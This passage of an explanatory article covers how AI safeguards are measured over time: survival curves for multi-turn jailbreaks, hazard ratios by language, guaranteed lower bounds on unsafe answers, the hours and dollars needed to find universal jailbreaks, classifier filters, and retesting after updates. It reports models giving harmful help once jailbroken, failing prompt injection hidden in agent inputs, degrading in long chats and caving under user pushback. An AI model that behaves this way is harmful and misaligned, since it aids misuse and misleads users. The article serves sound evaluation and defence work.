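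Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by adding up the cumulative share of prompts broken after each of the 10 plans. In the five-run example, the same sum over 10 turns is 4.1, and it would be 10 if every run had failed on the first turn. The sum distinguishes models that reach the same final attack success rate at different speeds. Qwen3-Next was the weakest by this measure too, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest.

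STING completed a whole plan on about 85% of prompts against Qwen3-Next and 29% against Claude. The other 71% of Claude's results are censored, meaning that testing ended before STING completed a plan, so it is unknown whether Claude would have withstood more plans.

The researchers also used a Cox model to compare attacks in English with attacks in six other languages. Earlier studies of chatbots had found weaker safeguards in languages with less training data. In this study, 13 of the 18 hazard ratios were statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value at which the risk is the same as in English. Gemini 3 Flash had a higher risk in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English. Qwen3-Next had a lower risk in Hindi and Telugu, and the interval for its Telugu hazard ratio was 0.44 to 0.74.

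In Telugu, the agent often tried to help but used the tools imperfectly and left the harmful task unfinished, so the result is not evidence of better refusals. A hazard ratio for success depends on both the agent's willingness to help and its ability. A more capable agent could therefore become easier to misuse even if its refusals did not change.

More reasoning did not always make models safer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored 12% to 15% lower on harmful tasks than the non-reasoning version. GPT-5.1 was safest at its medium reasoning setting and slightly less safe at the high one.

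Of three simple defences tested on Qwen3-Next, an instruction to behave safely worked best. It cut the harmful-task score by 37% on average, but also cut the score on harmless tasks by 6%. OpenAI's moderation filter cut the harmful-task score by 10%. Meta's Prompt Guard, which checks user messages for jailbreaks, cut it by less than 4% in English and hardly at all in other languages, perhaps because each message seemed harmless on its own.

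The experiment compared finished models from different developers, so it shows how long each one avoided harmful behaviour but not how much safety training contributed.

### A guaranteed number of safe answers

Survival analysis can also give a lower bound on how many answers a model will produce before an unsafe one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that assigns each prompt a bound L. The aim is that for at least a chosen share of new prompts, such as 90%, the first unsafe answer comes at attempt L or later.

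If each answer to a prompt had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the best bound at the 90% level would be 11, because the first 10 answers would all be safe with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%. If the chance were one in a million, the bound would be about 105,000. A tester who sampled 10 answers would usually see nothing unsafe at the 1% rate, and almost certainly nothing at the one-in-a-million rate.

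The method works in three steps:

- Train a model on one set of prompts to predict how soon an unsafe answer might come, from cautious predictions to optimistic ones.
- Sample answers to a second set of prompts, up to a limit fixed in advance for each prompt, and estimate how often each level of prediction is too high. Prompts whose limit falls below the prediction cannot settle the question, so the others receive extra weight to make up for them.
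- Choose the most optimistic level whose estimated error rate stays within 10%.

The guarantee holds for any language model, even if the first step predicts badly. The price is a margin that the tester must subtract from the 90%:

margin = √((2γ² + 5)/n × ln(1/δ))

Here n is the number of prompts in the second set, γ is the largest weight, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 prompts, a largest weight of 10 and δ at 5%, the margin is 25 percentage points, so a target of 90% guarantees only 65%. With a largest weight of 2, the margin falls to 6 points, but smaller weights require more sampling. Davidov and colleagues therefore designed a way to divide a fixed sampling budget among the prompts so that the weights stay low.

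The method allows successive answers to a prompt to depend on one another, so it could cover a conversation in which an attacker adapts. But new prompts must come from the same population as the test prompts, and attackers can look for prompts outside it. The guarantee is also an average over prompts and does not identify which ones make up the unprotected 10%. The experiments on real data measured toxic text from Llama 3.2, a much milder failure than help with a weapon.

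In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied a related failure, in which models gave wrong answers rather than harmful ones. They challenged nine models up to eight times after a correct answer and recorded when each model first abandoned it. Abrupt changes between one user message and the next sharply raised the risk that a model would abandon its answer.

A Cox model requires effects to stay proportional over time, but the effects of such changes did not. Models that let each factor stretch or shrink the time to failure had about half the prediction error. Tests of harmful behaviour also need a check for proportional effects before anyone relies on a single hazard ratio.

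### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of its safety training could degrade in long ones. For example, the chatbot might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but violate its safeguards after many more messages. This can happen even when the user isn't trying to get around them.

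OpenAI has since tested for it in extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users that respond to what the model writes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gave a higher share of safe messages than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

The percentage of safe messages can make a model look safer in long conversations than it is. If 99% of messages are safe and failures are independent, about 63% of conversations with 100 model messages contain at least one failure. The percentage also does not show whether failures come early or late in a conversation.

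Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, found that every leading model it tested failed against some multi-turn attacks. The lowest attack success rate was 7.89%, for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. This also shows that conversations can break safeguards, but it doesn't show that the chance of failure at each turn rises as a conversation continues.

A more direct test would put the same harmful request at turn 1, 10 or 100 of otherwise harmless conversations. Kim and colleagues came close to this by lengthening prompts with harmless or meaningless text. They found that models gave harmful answers more often near the maximum length. Their results on small open-weight models make OpenAI's account plausible, but the cause could differ in a conversation where the model has written half the text.

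### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many harmful requests. It is more dangerous than a jailbreak that gets only one harmful answer, because a project such as building a weapon takes many answers. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

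On requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. They used a publicly known weakness to break the first but needed a new attack for the second. The newer defences therefore took about 40 times as long to break, but the two attacks worked about equally well once found. AISI's jailbreaks generally produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

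Each figure comes from one search of one system, so the testers' skill and luck could explain part of the difference. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours.

Other harmful requests had much weaker protection. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of AISI's attack team, says it took 5 hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to break those against other harmful content. Open-weight models took about a fifteenth of the effort to break. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into their defences.

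By 2026, defences against hacking requests seemed to have improved too. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times story from May, reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The article does not specify how many kinds of request the method worked on, so the six-hour figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

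FAR.AI instead measured the effort of jailbreaking a model in dollars. Its researchers automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a combination that worked in every domain cost $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5, and that finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

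The earlier figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound, and it applies to an attacker who puts in little effort. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### Separating training from filters

These figures in hours and dollars apply to whole systems, including their filters. To measure what safety training contributes, testers have to run the same attacks with and without the filters.

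In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with separate models that block harmful requests and answers. These classifiers learned from examples that a language model wrote to fit a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In an automated test with about 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the classifiers. Claude's training had stopped 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest.

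Davies says that his team found a number of attacks on the classifiers and worked with Anthropic on fixes.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which judges an answer together with the request that led to it, since either may look harmless alone. A lightweight check of Claude's internal activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. This reduces the compute needed to run the filter and the number of harmless requests it blocks.

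OpenAI also added filters that read activations. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI mainly strengthened the filters for GPT-5.6 and then the model's own training for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card reports tests of the models without filters. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts each model refused.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
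| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The table exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI generated the prompts with programs instructed to defeat its earlier models. A new model could do better simply because the prompts weren't written to defeat it. But half of the prompts came from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not merely learned to recognise one program's attacks.

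OpenAI also tested models against attackers that adapt over several turns. It counted a model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if the model withstood all n, so plotting the success rate against n gives a survival curve. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is stronger evidence that its training helped against new attacks.

Two tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to attacks owed more to its filters than to its refusals. Without the filters, the model refused at most about one in ten of OpenAI's biological jailbreaks, but the complete system withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. The tests used different attacks, and OpenAI's were unusually hard for this model, so the results can't be used to calculate exactly how much the filters contributed.

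Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5 to rely on classifiers. It shares its underlying model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but when its classifiers detect a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 performs far better. The underlying model still has the dangerous ability, but the classifiers restrict access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards.

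A model's refusals and a separate filter protect best when they fail on different attacks. Suppose the model lets 8.5% of attacks through and the filter misses 5%. If the failures are independent, about 0.4% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model, 5% do. OpenAI trains its model to refuse biological requests separately from the filters to make shared failures less likely.

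### Testing again after updates and repairs

A developer has to run a full set of tests at release, including attacks that adapt to the new model, and repeat them after each update because further training can weaken refusals. The developer also has to check any filters that read activations. The same harmful request produces different activations in different models, so OpenAI trains these filters separately for each model.

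When researchers publish a new class of attack, the developer has to try it on models already in use, because earlier tests reveal little about how those models will respond. After a repair, repeating the original attack shows only that this version of it no longer works. Testers also need to try variations, search again for other attacks, and send harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

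OpenAI did most of this for Astra. Old jailbreaks worked no better than before, and systematic variations of known attacks produced no working exploits in OpenAI's hacking test. A search for new methods found jailbreaks that could be used to get help developing exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Part of the automated testing used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Four outside companies then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

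The internal testers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' written policies, which ordinary attackers cannot. It is therefore more reassuring when they fail to find an attack, but when they do find one, it is harder to tell how much effort an outsider would need.

SecureBio, an outside organisation that tests for biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of harmless requests it blocked also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. A developer who repaired a safeguard and retested only the attacks would miss this increase.

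Repeating a test on successive versions can also measure the size of a delay. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, attacked agents with harmful instructions hidden in the material they read. The estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If the hazard, or chance of success on each attempt, were constant for each model, the hazard ratio would be 0.28, and an attacker would need about 53 attempts on Astra to reach 27%. The true number is probably higher, because attacks succeed first in the easiest scenarios.

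Few studies have followed deployed models through their updates. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, studied real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The toxicity of the models' replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower, although users' messages were as toxic as before. A random reply from after the drop would be less toxic than a random reply from before it about 61% of the time.

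Creo and colleagues attribute the fall to model updates. The timing fits, but the effects of training and filters cannot be separated in the data, which concern toxic language in models that are now old.

Comparing versions also requires agreement on what counts as a failure. According to Heal Security, Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If such discoveries came at random at a constant rate, the average time to find one would be at least about 330 hours, with 95% confidence. Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker announced that he had bypassed the safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak.

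Whether Fable 5 survived for days or longer therefore depends on what counts as a failure. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, and OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system. With a shared scale, testers could separately record the time to a minor failure and to a serious one.

### Outside evaluators and audits

Independent testers have recently gained the access they need for repeated testing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work.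 The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such evaluators could compare a model before and after safety training, and with and without its filters, though neither arrangement guarantees that they will. Outsiders usually cannot make these comparisons.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Safeguards can change several times between audits. FAR.AI published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol at the end of July 2026, and five weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with new safety training.
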